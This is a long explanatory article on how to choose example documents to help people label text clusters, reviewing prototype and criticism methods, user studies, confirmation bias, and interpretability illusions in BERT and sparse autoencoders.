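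They also calculated which single document would best teach a topic model. In small examples with two topics, the best document was often a mixture of both, which would rank below a purer document in a list for either topic. In a model of 1,000 film synopses with 16 topics, the best synopsis for teaching the whole model was that of *Brokeback Mountain*, which touches on many of the topics. The best for teaching a topic about war was that of *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses that were most probable under the model, ignoring what else might explain them, were dramas unrelated to war.

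That comparison makes Bayesian teaching look better than a comparison with an ordinary ranked list would. For the war topic, a synopsis's closeness to the topic's words predicted its teaching score very well, with a correlation of magnitude 0.93. For the whole model, the magnitude was 0.69. An analyst who wants one example of one topic would therefore lose little by using the simpler closeness score. The case for Bayesian teaching is stronger when the examples have to convey several topics at once.

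The calculation is also too large to do exactly, because it sums over every possible way to assign a document's words to topics. A 64-word synopsis with 16 topics has about 10⁷⁷ possible assignments, so Eaves and Shafto estimated the sum by sampling. Their learner was LDA itself, which is given the number of topics and uses only word counts. People consider other hypotheses and notice other things, so a set that is ideal for LDA may not be ideal for them.

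*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) defines the best set of examples as the one that balances the learner's future errors against the teacher's effort. For someone labelling clusters, the effort could be the number of documents to read, and no more examples would be added once the next one would reduce errors too little to justify reading it.

### What counts as similar?

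A prototype method can represent only the differences that its similarity measure detects. Poché and colleagues stress that the space in which the software computes distances matters a great deal. An embedding that mainly reflected style would divide the hospital cluster into agency reports, opinion columns and interviews, and even three well-chosen prototypes could all be about funding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used raw pixels for handwritten digits but embeddings from a neural network for photographs of dogs, and Jitkrittum lists the effect of those embeddings among his open questions. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* describes how to adjust the representation so that the MMD distinguishes better between two collections.

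The choice of kernel affects the prototypes even if the embedding is good. With a very large $\gamma$, every document resembles only itself, and with a very small one, all documents look alike. In both cases, nearly every selection of a given size gets the same score, so the prototypes are more or less arbitrary. Plain cosine similarity reduces the MMD to a comparison of average directions, so two selections with the same average get the same score even if their documents are distributed differently around it.

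Similarities between real texts are also less clear-cut than 0 and 1. Suppose a funding article and a staffing article have a similarity of 0.8, and a veterinary article has a similarity of 0.7 to either. With one funding and one staffing prototype, the witness values are −0.02 for the hospital articles and 0.03 for the veterinary ones. The order hasn't changed, but ordinary variation between articles could now easily put a hospital article first.

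An analyst can check for this by rerunning the selection with another embedding or value of $\gamma$. If the new prototypes cover the same subjects, it doesn't matter that they are different articles.

### Is a criticism a rare case, an error or noise?

Researchers don't agree on what a criticism is. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), another version of the ProtoDash paper, equates criticisms with outliers in its abstract. In a review of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that NIPS published in 2016, the reviewer complained that the criticism step looked like outlier detection but that the paper didn't compare it with any outlier detection method.

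Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler's random forest software could find both prototypes and outliers, as Kuchar (2026) recounts in *RFX-Fuse*. Before rescaling, an item's outlier score is the size of its group divided by the sum of its squared similarities to the other members. With the invented similarities, the score is 2.2 for a funding or staffing article and 10.1 for a veterinary one. For a garbled web page that resembles nothing else, the sum is 0 and the score is infinite.

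The witness function ranks them differently. With one funding and one staffing prototype, its value is 0.10 for a veterinary article but only 0.001 for the garbled page, because the only document in 1,000 that the page resembles is itself. The function favours groups that the prototypes have missed over single odd documents. Its values also depend on the prototypes. Once one of ten prototypes is a veterinary article, the witness value of the other veterinary articles is 0, while their outlier score is unchanged.

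Noise can still be chosen as a criticism. The diversity term never penalises the garbled page, so the page becomes more likely to be chosen as the missed groups run out. If an analyst asks for ten criticisms of a cluster that has one missed group, many of the ten will probably be of little interest.

A criticism may represent something real in the data without being about the subject. For two breeds of dog, MMD-critic's criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo describe the costumes as unusual but potentially frequent, and someone training a classifier might well want to know about them. The lack of color in the black-and-white picture is a property of the photograph, not the breed.

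To help readers decide, the software could print beside each criticism the number of documents that are very similar to it. A veterinary article would have 99 and the garbled page none. A criticism with many similar documents belongs to a group that the label should take into account, unless the group is a batch of files with the same fault. Someone would still have to read the criticisms that have no similar documents, because one of them could be important, such as the only complaint about an injury in a cluster of complaints about parking.

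## What have user studies found?

Prototypes and criticisms have a clear mathematical rationale, but only experiments can show whether people learn more from them than from random examples. Researchers have run few such experiments, and most used images, which people can take in much faster than articles.

### A pilot study with four participants

The most direct comparison is a pilot study that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran in 2016 to test MMD-critic (Jitkrittum's slides reprint the page with the results). Each question showed six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph drawn at random from one of the groups. Participants had to say which group the photograph came from. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

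Participants saw the groups in four forms. The "all images" form had 100 images per species. The other three had equal numbers of images, so criticisms replaced some prototypes instead of adding to them.

| What participants saw | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
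| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Four men each went through all four conditions in a balanced order. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, which leaves 72 scored answers, or about 18 per condition. The slides for Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's talk list three participants, which would mean only 13 or 14 answers per condition.

With 18 answers, the Wilson interval is about 66% to 96% for prototypes with criticisms, 52% to 89% for prototypes alone, and 33% to 75% for random images. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent answers and only four people gave them.

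The best condition produced roughly 16 correct answers, compared with 10 for random images. If the two conditions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time. This is a reason to run a bigger study, but weak evidence by itself. The evidence for criticisms is weaker still, since a rise from 75% to 87.5% is only about two answers in 18. An experiment would need about 150 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

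One person may account for the whole gain. If the standard deviation of 41 points describes the spread among four people who averaged 75%, one of them must have scored below 15% with prototypes alone, because nobody can score above 100%. The other three must then have averaged at least 95%, which is higher than the average with criticisms.

Participants did no better with 100 images per species than with a small random sample, and took about half a minute longer per question. The large set presumably contained everything a good selection could show, but people couldn't find it. One participant said it was confusing to look for hidden patterns in so many images.

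A reviewer for NIPS pointed out that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The study had no such condition, so it can't show that MMD-critic's way of finding criticisms matters.

The test photographs were also drawn at random from each group, so accuracy depended mostly on common cases. If a tenth of a group looks unusual, 18 questions will include about two of its unusual photographs. Similarly, someone who knew that the hospital cluster covered funding and staffing, but didn't know that it also covered veterinary clinics, could still recognise 90% of its articles. A test like this is not well suited to measuring what criticisms add.

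Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called the study preliminary and planned a larger one. None of the later studies described below repeats all four conditions, but several test one part of the comparison.

### A real recipe or a list of ingredients?

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) ran a study with 24 people to test their Bayesian Case Model, which gives each cluster one prototype. Each person assigned 16 recipes to clusters, with four to six clusters to choose from each time. They saw each recipe's ingredients but not its name or instructions.

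For half of the questions, people saw the ingredients of a prototype recipe for each cluster. For the other half, the clusters came from LDA, and people saw a list of each cluster's top ingredients, as long as the corresponding prototype recipe. People assigned 85.9% of the recipes correctly with the prototypes (about 165 of 192) and 71.3% with the lists (about 137 of 192). The difference was statistically significant, and the study collected more than ten times as many answers per condition as the MMD-critic pilot.

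To make the comparison fair, Kim, Rudin and Shah reran LDA from different starting points until they could recognise the correct clusters in its output. Two people, one of them the first author, labelled every recipe by hand, and both models' assignments matched these labels. The difference in accuracy therefore probably came from how the clusters were presented. A real recipe shows ingredients that someone would use together, whereas a list of top ingredients can mix those of several dishes. A topic's top words can likewise come from largely unrelated documents.

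This is a good argument for showing at least one real document from a text cluster and not only keywords, but it doesn't help an analyst choose which document to show. No participants saw a random recipe from each cluster, which would also have been a real dish. The model's prototype for a cluster of chilli recipes was "Generic Chili Recipe", but a chilli recipe picked at random might have worked nearly as well.

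### Examples chosen to teach

Two studies of Bayesian teaching, which builds on work by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, did compare chosen examples with random ones.

Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, trained a model to sort photographs of children's faces by emotion. They told 105 online workers that a robot had learned to sort faces into categories, without saying that the categories were emotions. On each trial, people saw three example faces from each of two unnamed categories and predicted where the robot would put a new face. One group saw the example sets that should teach the model's categories best, a second saw random sets, and a third saw the sets that should teach them worst.

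| Examples | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most helpful sets | 72.5% |
| Random sets | 69.3% |
| Least helpful sets | 66.6% |

Vong and colleagues report a significant effect of the examples, but their planned test gave the random group a weight of zero, so it effectively compared the best sets with the worst. The best sets' advantage of 3.2 percentage points over random sets is therefore less certain, and it is small. People scored only 6 points lower with the worst sets than with the best, which suggests that they relied heavily on what they already knew about faces.

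In this model, a set teaches a category well if the average of its three faces is close to the average of the whole category. The method doesn't select faces to show how much the category varies, so the experiment mainly tests whether showing the middle of a category helps. All three groups heard that the robot's examples would be helpful, although this was true for only one group. People who know that examples are random may interpret them differently.

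In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with everyday photographs. Their 631 participants predicted which of two categories, such as barn or flagpole, an image classifier would choose. Of these participants, 419 saw two example images for each category, and about half of the 419 saw examples chosen to be helpful. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the trials.

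People who saw examples were not significantly better overall at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw none. Among those who saw examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction when the classifier was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Without any explanation, people tended to expect the classifier to agree with them, and helpful examples mostly strengthened that expectation.

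Some participants also saw maps of the parts of each image that the classifier relied on. The maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, helpful examples did little to improve people's predictions of decisions they wouldn't expect an algorithm to make. This is a concern for anyone who reads examples to understand a cluster. An analyst can easily guess that an algorithm will group an article about nurses' pay with other articles about hospitals, but she needs to find out about unexpected decisions, such as the inclusion of veterinary clinics.

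For the random condition in this experiment, Yang and colleagues scored possible sets of examples for helpfulness and drew sets evenly from the whole range of scores. If most possible sets are fairly helpful, this procedure shows people more misleading examples than a simple random draw would, which would exaggerate the advantage of the helpful examples.

### Describing where an image model fails

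In the studies above, people chose between groups they were shown. An analyst who labels a cluster has to write the description herself. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this harder task in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They asked 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience to describe the kinds of photograph in which a model failed to detect an object.

The images came from three sources. Two were slice discovery methods, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, which cluster images by their embeddings while taking the model's errors into account, so that each slice should contain similar images with a high error rate. The third, a baseline, was a random sample of all the images in which the model had missed the object. Johnson and colleagues took four sets of images from each source for each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli),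 60 sets in all.

Students saw the top 20 images of a set, with the errors marked. They wrote one description of the group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the images that matched it, and rated how hard the set was to describe. Three students described each set, for a total of 180 descriptions.

To check a description, Johnson and colleagues collected a new sample of images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. For 44 descriptions they couldn't find the 15 matching images they required, so the correctness results cover the other 136.

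| Source of the images | Correct descriptions (standard error) | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% (6.8) | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% (7.9) | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% (6.7) | 8.8 |

Students found significantly more matching images in the slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot than in the random errors. But for correctness, only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. The 14-point gap between PlaneSpot and random errors could well be due to chance. About half of the descriptions written from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong, so an engineer who acted on them without checking would often collect new training data for a problem that didn't exist.

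The number of matching images did not predict whether a description was correct. For the two slice discovery methods together, the correlation was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from these methods.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out errors that don't represent the model's performance on a whole group. For example, a model might miss 10% of all giraffes and also 10% of giraffes beside trees (20 out of 200), so the trees make no difference. But a slice of those 20 misses would look like strong evidence that the trees matter, because every image would match the description "giraffes beside trees". A student shown that slice wouldn't see the 180 giraffes beside trees that the model detected. Several students said they would have liked to see more than the top 20 images.

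The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

The baseline images in this study came from all of the model's errors on an object, so they probably mixed several kinds of failure that no single description could fit. To test the choice of examples alone, Johnson and colleagues would also have had to compare each slice's ranked images with random images from the same slice.

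They also relied on a ranking to check the descriptions. They used CLIP to rank images by similarity to each description and kept up to the first 40 that actually matched it. If the model performs differently on such clear matches than on the rest of the group, some verdicts will be wrong. This shortcut was hard to avoid with 180 descriptions, but it makes the percentages approximate.

### Typical examples or close ones?

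Two more recent studies tested prototypes in other tasks, though neither included random examples.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a model had classified handwritten digits correctly. Each digit came with three training images from the class the model had predicted. The digits were in Kannada, an Indian script, and the study recruited native English speakers so that they would have to rely on these images. One group saw the images that were most similar to the digit according to the model.

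The other group saw images that were typical of the class. Ford and Keane built a prototype for each class by taking the median value of every pixel, then chose training images that differed least from the prototype in the regions that mattered most to the model. These images were on average farther from the digit than the first group's images, but closer to the middle of the class.

People who saw typical images made the right judgement 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the closest images. In particular, they were better at noticing errors. When asked to rate how correct the model was from 1 to 5, they gave its errors an average of 2.49, while the other group gave them 2.83. Both groups rated its correct answers at about 4.3, so typical images did not make people more suspicious overall.

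A likely explanation is that the closest matches make an error look reasonable. If someone writes a 4 that the model mistakes for a 7, the most similar 7s will be the ones that look like that 4. Typical 7s show the mismatch more clearly. An analyst checking whether a doubtful document belongs in a cluster could have the same problem. If the software shows her the most similar documents in the cluster, she may see a veterinary article beside other veterinary articles and conclude that it fits.

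The 5-point gain is modest and comes from one collection of clean, centred images. It also applies to people checking a particular item against a given class. Someone trying to work out what an unnamed group contains may need to see more variety than three typical examples show.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) used prototypes to explain a program that learned to drive a simulated racing car. The method automatically selected one scene to represent each action, such as accelerating or braking. One group of 25 people saw these scenes, while another group of 25 read that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations.

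In ten ordinary situations, where the car drove safely, the two groups gave similar ratings. The car failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and obstacles. People who had seen the prototypes were more likely to expect this, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. But the control group had seen no example scenes. A few random scenes of ordinary driving might also have shown people that the new roads were unlike those the program had learned from.

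*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) studies how people choose examples to teach others. Its 24 participants imagined they were astrobiologists training new colleagues to recognise alien species. In each of nine trials, they looked at members of a species and picked one, two or three to teach someone else what the species was like. Researchers can use these choices to measure how closely a selection method imitates a human teacher, but they would also have to give the choices to learners to find out whether people choose well.

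### Speed, preference and confidence

Most of these studies measured more than accuracy, and the measures often gave different answers.

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy | Speed | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Khanna and Koyejo | Prototypes and criticisms against random images | Higher, but on about 18 answers each | Similar | Preferred prototypes and criticisms |
| Kim, Rudin and Shah | Prototype recipe against top ingredients | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
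| Yang and colleagues | Helpful against random examples | Higher only when the classifier was right | – | Small preference for helpful examples |
| Johnson and colleagues | Discovered slices against random errors | Significantly higher for DOMINO only | – | Both methods' slices easier to describe |
| Ford and Keane | Typical against closest images | Higher | Faster | No significant difference |

Better examples don't always save time. In the MMD-critic pilot, people were fastest with prototypes alone and took about 20 seconds longer per question when some of the images were criticisms. The unusual images may have made people reconsider what the group had in common. In the recipe study, people took about 32 seconds per question in both conditions. In Ford and Keane's study, people were more accurate and faster with typical images than with the closest images, taking 12.9 seconds per digit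 instead of 15.7.

People's opinions of the examples are a poor guide to what they have learned. Participants in the recipe study scored almost 15 percentage points higher with prototypes but did not prefer them, and Kim, Rudin and Shah conclude that people were unaware of the improvement. In Ford and Keane's study, typical images helped participants judge the model but had no significant effect on how helpful participants found the examples or how much they trusted the system. A developer who chose a selection method by asking users which examples they liked could miss a difference in accuracy.

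People can also prefer a selection that has no proven advantage. Vamshi and Yang asked people how well prototypes represented each of the car's actions. People rated the automatically chosen and human-chosen prototypes about equally for acceleration and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings show that people found the scenes plausible, but they don't show which scenes would better help people predict what the car would do.

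Ideally, people would be confident in correct cluster labels and doubtful of wrong ones, so higher average confidence is not necessarily an improvement. Johnson and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they asked students how hard each slice was to describe. The students found PlaneSpot's slices significantly easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions were not significantly more likely to be correct.

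### The missing comparison for text clusters

None of these experiments compared the labels people write for the same text clusters after seeing top-ranked documents, random documents, or prototypes with criticisms. ProxAnn gave all its readers the same kind of exemplars, and Eklund and colleagues compared random texts only with keywords. Any claim that random documents lead to better labels than top-ranked ones, or the reverse, therefore rests on reasoning about how each selection method works and on experiments with other kinds of data.

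In a direct test, different readers would see the same number of documents from each cluster, chosen in one of the three ways. Each reader would write a label and rate her confidence in it. Other people, who had not seen the examples, would then judge whether the label fits each document in a fresh random sample from the cluster and from neighbouring clusters. Their judgements would show how much of the cluster the label covers and whether it is so broad, like "news", that it covers the neighbouring clusters too.

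The test would need many clusters as well as many readers. All three selections should lead to much the same label in a uniform cluster, but they could lead to very different labels in a mixed one like the hospital cluster. An average over mostly uniform clusters might therefore show almost no effect, even if the choice of documents mattered a great deal in the mixed ones. Researchers would also have to score rare subjects separately, because a random test sample of 30 articles from the hospital cluster would contain only about three on veterinary clinics.

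Results for articles might well differ from those for images. People can see at a glance that a photograph shows a fox, but ten articles take much longer to read, and each may cover several subjects. Readers with little time might skim a random sample and miss what the articles have in common, which would favour top-ranked documents. A good experiment would therefore record reading times and compare the selections twice, once giving readers the same number of documents and once giving them the same number of minutes.

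## How can chosen examples confirm a wrong first impression?

A reader in a hurry may settle on a label after two or three documents. If the label is wrong, the remaining documents often don't correct it. An analyst may pick quotations that suit the label she already has in mind, and a reader may check her label only on documents she expects it to fit. A ranking rule can also return documents so alike that almost any label seems right.

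### Quotations that suit the label

A large group usually contains enough examples to support a wrong label. An analyst who had decided that the hospital cluster was about veterinary care could print ten accurate quotations, all from articles about veterinary clinics. In a cluster of 1,000 documents, a label that fits only 1% of them still has ten examples.

If she read just 30 random articles, she would have a 59% chance of finding at least three about veterinary clinics, and could quote those three. They could still mislead her readers, even though the 30 were drawn at random, because she would have chosen which ones to quote. Readers could judge the label only if she also reported that it fitted three of the 30.

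This kind of selection can happen in good faith. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire and colleagues discuss a 2008 study of computational linguistics papers. The researchers labelled one topic "Classical MT" and another "Statistical MT" (MT is machine translation), and concluded that the field had shifted from the first approach to the second. Hingmire and colleagues object that the researchers never explained how they chose the labels. The researchers also labelled a topic "Categorial Grammar" although neither word was among its top ten words. That label is defensible, since one of the ten was "lambek" and the Lambek calculus is a kind of categorial grammar. But an outsider can't tell whether such a label comes from expertise or from what the experts expected to find, and quotations picked by the same experts wouldn't show which.

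### Checking a label where it should fit

Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) describes a well-known psychology experiment on how people test their ideas. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers and heard whether each one followed the rule. The rule was that the numbers had to be in increasing order.

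Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes both times, as it would be for every other set that fits her idea. She can discover her mistake only by trying a set that breaks her rule, such as 5, 11, 40, and hearing that it follows the real one.

Six of the 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion. Wason had designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead people. The results therefore show that people can be misled this way, but not how often it happens with everyday problems.

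Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, in which people test cases they expect to have the property in question. This strategy is good in many realistic situations, and it differs from avoiding contrary evidence because a positive test can fail. In Wason's task, however, positive tests couldn't fail, because every set of numbers that fitted the narrower idea also fitted the real rule.

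Suppose a hypothesis and the truth each cover a share *p* of all cases, and a share *e* of all cases fits the hypothesis but not the truth. Because the two are the same size, another share *e* fits the truth but not the hypothesis. Checking a case that fits the hypothesis (a positive test) exposes an error with probability $e/p$, and checking one that doesn't fit exposes an error with probability $e/(1-p)$. The positive test is therefore $(1-p)/p$ times as likely to expose an error, which is 19 times as likely when *p* is 5%.

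The same reasoning applies to the label "hospital funding" if we judge it by which articles are in the hospital cluster. The cluster contains 1,000 of the corpus's 20,000 articles, and 150 of the 600 articles on hospital funding are in another cluster.

| How the reader checks the label | Chance that one article exposes an error |
|---|---|
| Takes any article on hospital funding and looks up its cluster | 25% |
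| Takes any article on another subject and looks up its cluster | 2.8% |
| Takes a random article from the hospital cluster and reads it | 55% |
| Searches the hospital cluster for articles on budgets and reads one | Close to 0% |

She would need to look up about 35 articles on other subjects to find one in the hospital cluster. Looking up articles on hospital funding is much more efficient, as Klayman and Ha's argument implies. But unlike Wason's participants, she has a complete list of the cases that satisfy the "rule", so she can read random members of the cluster, which is the best check in the table. Searching the cluster for budget stories feels much the same, but it can hardly ever prove her wrong.

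### Anchoring on the first clue

First impressions can also affect how people interpret evidence that doesn't fit. Hingmire and colleagues studied this in spring 2024 with 36 people. Twelve people with experience in natural language processing labelled topics from research papers in that field, fourteen labelled topics from US Senate speeches, and ten with experience in software design labelled topics from posts on a programming site.

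Each person saw five topics in random order. Each topic appeared as a column of its 25 most probable words, with no documents. People rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "This topic is easy to label", then wrote a label and explained all their answers. This produced 180 labels with explanations.

One Senate topic began with the words "freedom religious american history rights government" and had "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. Two people gave it different labels, and each kept their label despite noticing words that didn't fit. One started from the top two words and chose "Religious Freedom in American Government", but doubted whether the words about Cuba belonged. The other started from Cuba, war and freedom and chose "Spanish-American War", but found the words about religion puzzling.

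Hingmire and colleagues explain such cases by anchoring and adjustment. A few words stand out because they are familiar, recent or near the top of the list, and these suggest an initial idea. The person then adjusts that idea to fit the other words, but the result stays biased towards it. Current events can also provide the anchor. Some participants explained a topic about Russia and Ukraine by referring to the war going on in 2024, even though they knew the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017.

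People also judged the topics differently. Their agreement on the ten statements was only poor or moderate for eight of the 15 topics.

The study makes anchoring plausible but doesn't prove it caused the labels. Only the first author analysed the explanations, and nobody showed the same words in different orders to see whether the labels changed. One person thought a different order might have led to another label, while another said order made little difference.

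The results may not carry over to documents either. Reading a few speeches about Cuba would probably have shown whether the topic was about religious freedom or a war in 1898. But the first speech someone read could itself become an anchor. An experiment could test this by giving people the same ten documents in different orders.

### Ten sentences that all seem to match

Examples can support a wrong label even when the reader has no prior idea and gives every example equal attention. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found this when they tried to interpret BERT, a 2018 language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They used the model to turn each of 624,712 sentences into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer, and then read the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron.

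The sentences came from four corpora: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. On Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

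The Quora sentences alone would have fit several labels, because they were all about songs, all asked what something meant, and all contained a title in quotation marks.

To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues prepared 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked at each set and noted any property that at least three sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

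| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Across the four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Anyone who used only one corpus would have seen only part of this and could have confidently published a label based on it.

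The samples were small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks store features, notes that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. The Wilson intervals are 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The difference between top-ranked and random sentences is therefore secure, but neurons and random directions could still differ by a moderate amount in either direction.

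### What the random directions show

Finding a pattern is good evidence that a set of sentences is not random. By the rates in the table, annotators found patterns about six times as often in a neuron's top ten sentences as in random sets. But they found patterns equally often in the top sentences for random directions, so a convincing theme in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron has a special role in the model.

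The patterns were mostly real. When annotators found a pattern in a set of ten sentences, it covered an average of 6.8 sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. But a theme shared by a neuron's top ten sentences doesn't show that the neuron represents that theme everywhere.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that when one ranks high in some direction, similar ones tend to rank high too. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so it has different sentences at its edge. The annotators' imagination also played a part, with one annotator recording 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recording 40 patterns in 25 sets.

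A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top tens of many neurons. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others took up 48% of the top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

BERT may still have meaningful directions despite the result of the control. In roughly a quarter of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers examined in each corpus, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Some of these trends held in all four corpora. A random direction is also not meaningless noise, because it passes through a space that BERT learned from a great deal of text.

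Something similar could easily happen with clusters of embeddings. If an analyst picked an article at random and read the ten nearest to it, she would probably find a theme, whether or not those articles formed a distinct group. The theme in a cluster's top ten articles may therefore reflect the cluster less than it reflects the embedding, which places similar articles near each other.

### Later comparisons with random networks

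Interpretability researchers have since moved from studying single neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a larger network's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. These features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, so researchers have asked whether they pass the same kind of test.

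*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. The explanations often did about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially when the models were larger. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the explanations did little better than chance, so the test could detect features with no pattern.

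The random copies' features were mostly simpler and tended to respond to one or a few words, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. An explanation such as "the word 'hospital'" can be accurate without showing anything the network has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, and a decoder, which holds the direction the feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the language model's activity. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points. A language model described each of 200 features from up to 15 of its top examples, and a second model used each description to judge which of 100 other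 texts would activate the feature. The judgements were right 88% of the time for this version and 90% for the fully trained one.

That near-tie only weakly repeats the BERT result, because the restricted version could still train its encoder freely and so could learn which texts activate each feature. The version with a frozen random encoder is a closer match to BERT's random directions. Only about 30% of its features scored above 70%, so random choices did lower scores when the test went beyond the top examples.

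Shi and colleagues likewise stress that such controls leave parts of the autoencoder trained, and that the result depends on the task. In one test of whether editing features changed a model's output as intended, a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. In another, on a model that had learned chess, the best autoencoders recovered far more properties of the board than autoencoders trained on a random network, with coverage scores of 0.48 and 0.11. So random features don't always match trained ones, but a plausible description is too easy to obtain to serve as proof.

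### Allowing for how the examples were chosen

A reader could in principle avoid being misled by a ranked list if she took the ranking into account. Suppose she sees ten articles, all on hospital funding, and wonders whether the whole cluster is about funding or only 45% of it. If the ten were a random sample, they would be overwhelming evidence for the whole cluster, because a cluster that is 45% funding would produce such a sample only about once in 2,900 draws.

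But if the ranking favours funding articles, ten of them would appear at the top of either kind of cluster, so they provide almost no evidence about the rest. To correct for this, she would have to know both that the articles were top-ranked and which subjects the ranking favours, and she can't learn that from the top ten.

None of the user studies described earlier tested whether people make such corrections, but a test would be simple. Two groups would see the same ten documents, with one group told that they were a random sample and the other that they were the best matches. Both would estimate how much of the cluster the label fits. If the estimates were about the same, every list of examples would need a note stating the selection rule and explaining what it implies.

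### Which safeguards work?

Fixing the selection rule before reading prevents an analyst from choosing quotations to suit her label. This is mostly a proposal, supported by logic rather than by experiments with cluster labels. A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The BERT researchers used a fixed rule, selecting the examples with the ten highest values, and the illusion arose anyway.

Hingmire and colleagues propose a related record, a "topic card" that would state the purpose of the analysis, who interpreted each topic, their reasons, and how much the results depend on the interpretation. This would make a questionable label easier to challenge, but the paper only gives an example card and doesn't test whether using one improves labels.

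Some evidence supports using several independent readers. In the BERT study, single annotators found a pattern in 33% of their readings of random sets. Requiring both annotators to find one reduced this to 14%. For random directions, the rate fell only from 91% to 82%. A second reader helps to catch imaginary patterns, but not a real pattern that the selection rule has produced. Even when readers agree that a pattern exists, they may not have seen the same one.

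Readers who see the same examples also miss the same things. If three people read the same ten random articles from the hospital cluster, there is a 35% chance that none of them sees a veterinary article. If each reads a different ten, the chance falls to 4%, but they then have to tell each other what they found.

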